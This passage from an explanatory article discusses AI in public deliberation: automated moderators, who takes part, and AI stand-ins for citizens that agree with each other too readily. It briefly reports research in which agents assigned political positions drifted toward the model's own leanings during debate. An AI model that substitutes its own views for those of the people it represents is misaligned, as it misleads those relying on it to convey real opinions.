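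AI can also help people discuss issues with each other directly. A Stanford platform uses an automated moderator to run group discussions, which participants rated as highly as discussions with human moderators. Washington, D.C., introduced another platform for public discussion, Deliberation.io, in 2025. Systems like these leave persuasion to people, but they can't combine a thousand opinions in a few seconds.

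The use of AI may also affect who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, even a fair rule will combine the views of an unrepresentative group.

### A narrower range of opinion

Stand-ins may also agree with one another more than people would. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 debates in which agents for simulated people wrote a policy on swarms of AI agents. Every debate ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another, to force the agents to disagree. They also cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. The panel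 of 32 language models described earlier was similarly narrow.

Giving a model more facts about a person may not solve this. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) asked 391 people for their views on subjects such as a universal basic income, showed them three messages from other people, and asked again. Language models given the same messages, along with each person's starting opinion, background and personality, struggled to reproduce how people's views changed. A debate among such stand-ins is therefore poor evidence of what the real people would have concluded.

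The problem is smaller when a stand-in starts from a person's own words or choices. Anthis's participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't say. The food charity's models each learned from one person's decisions, so they have no shared set of opinions to drift towards. A public body that wanted to use stand-ins could check them by asking a random sample of the people they represent to debate the same question in person, then seeing how far apart the two groups end up.
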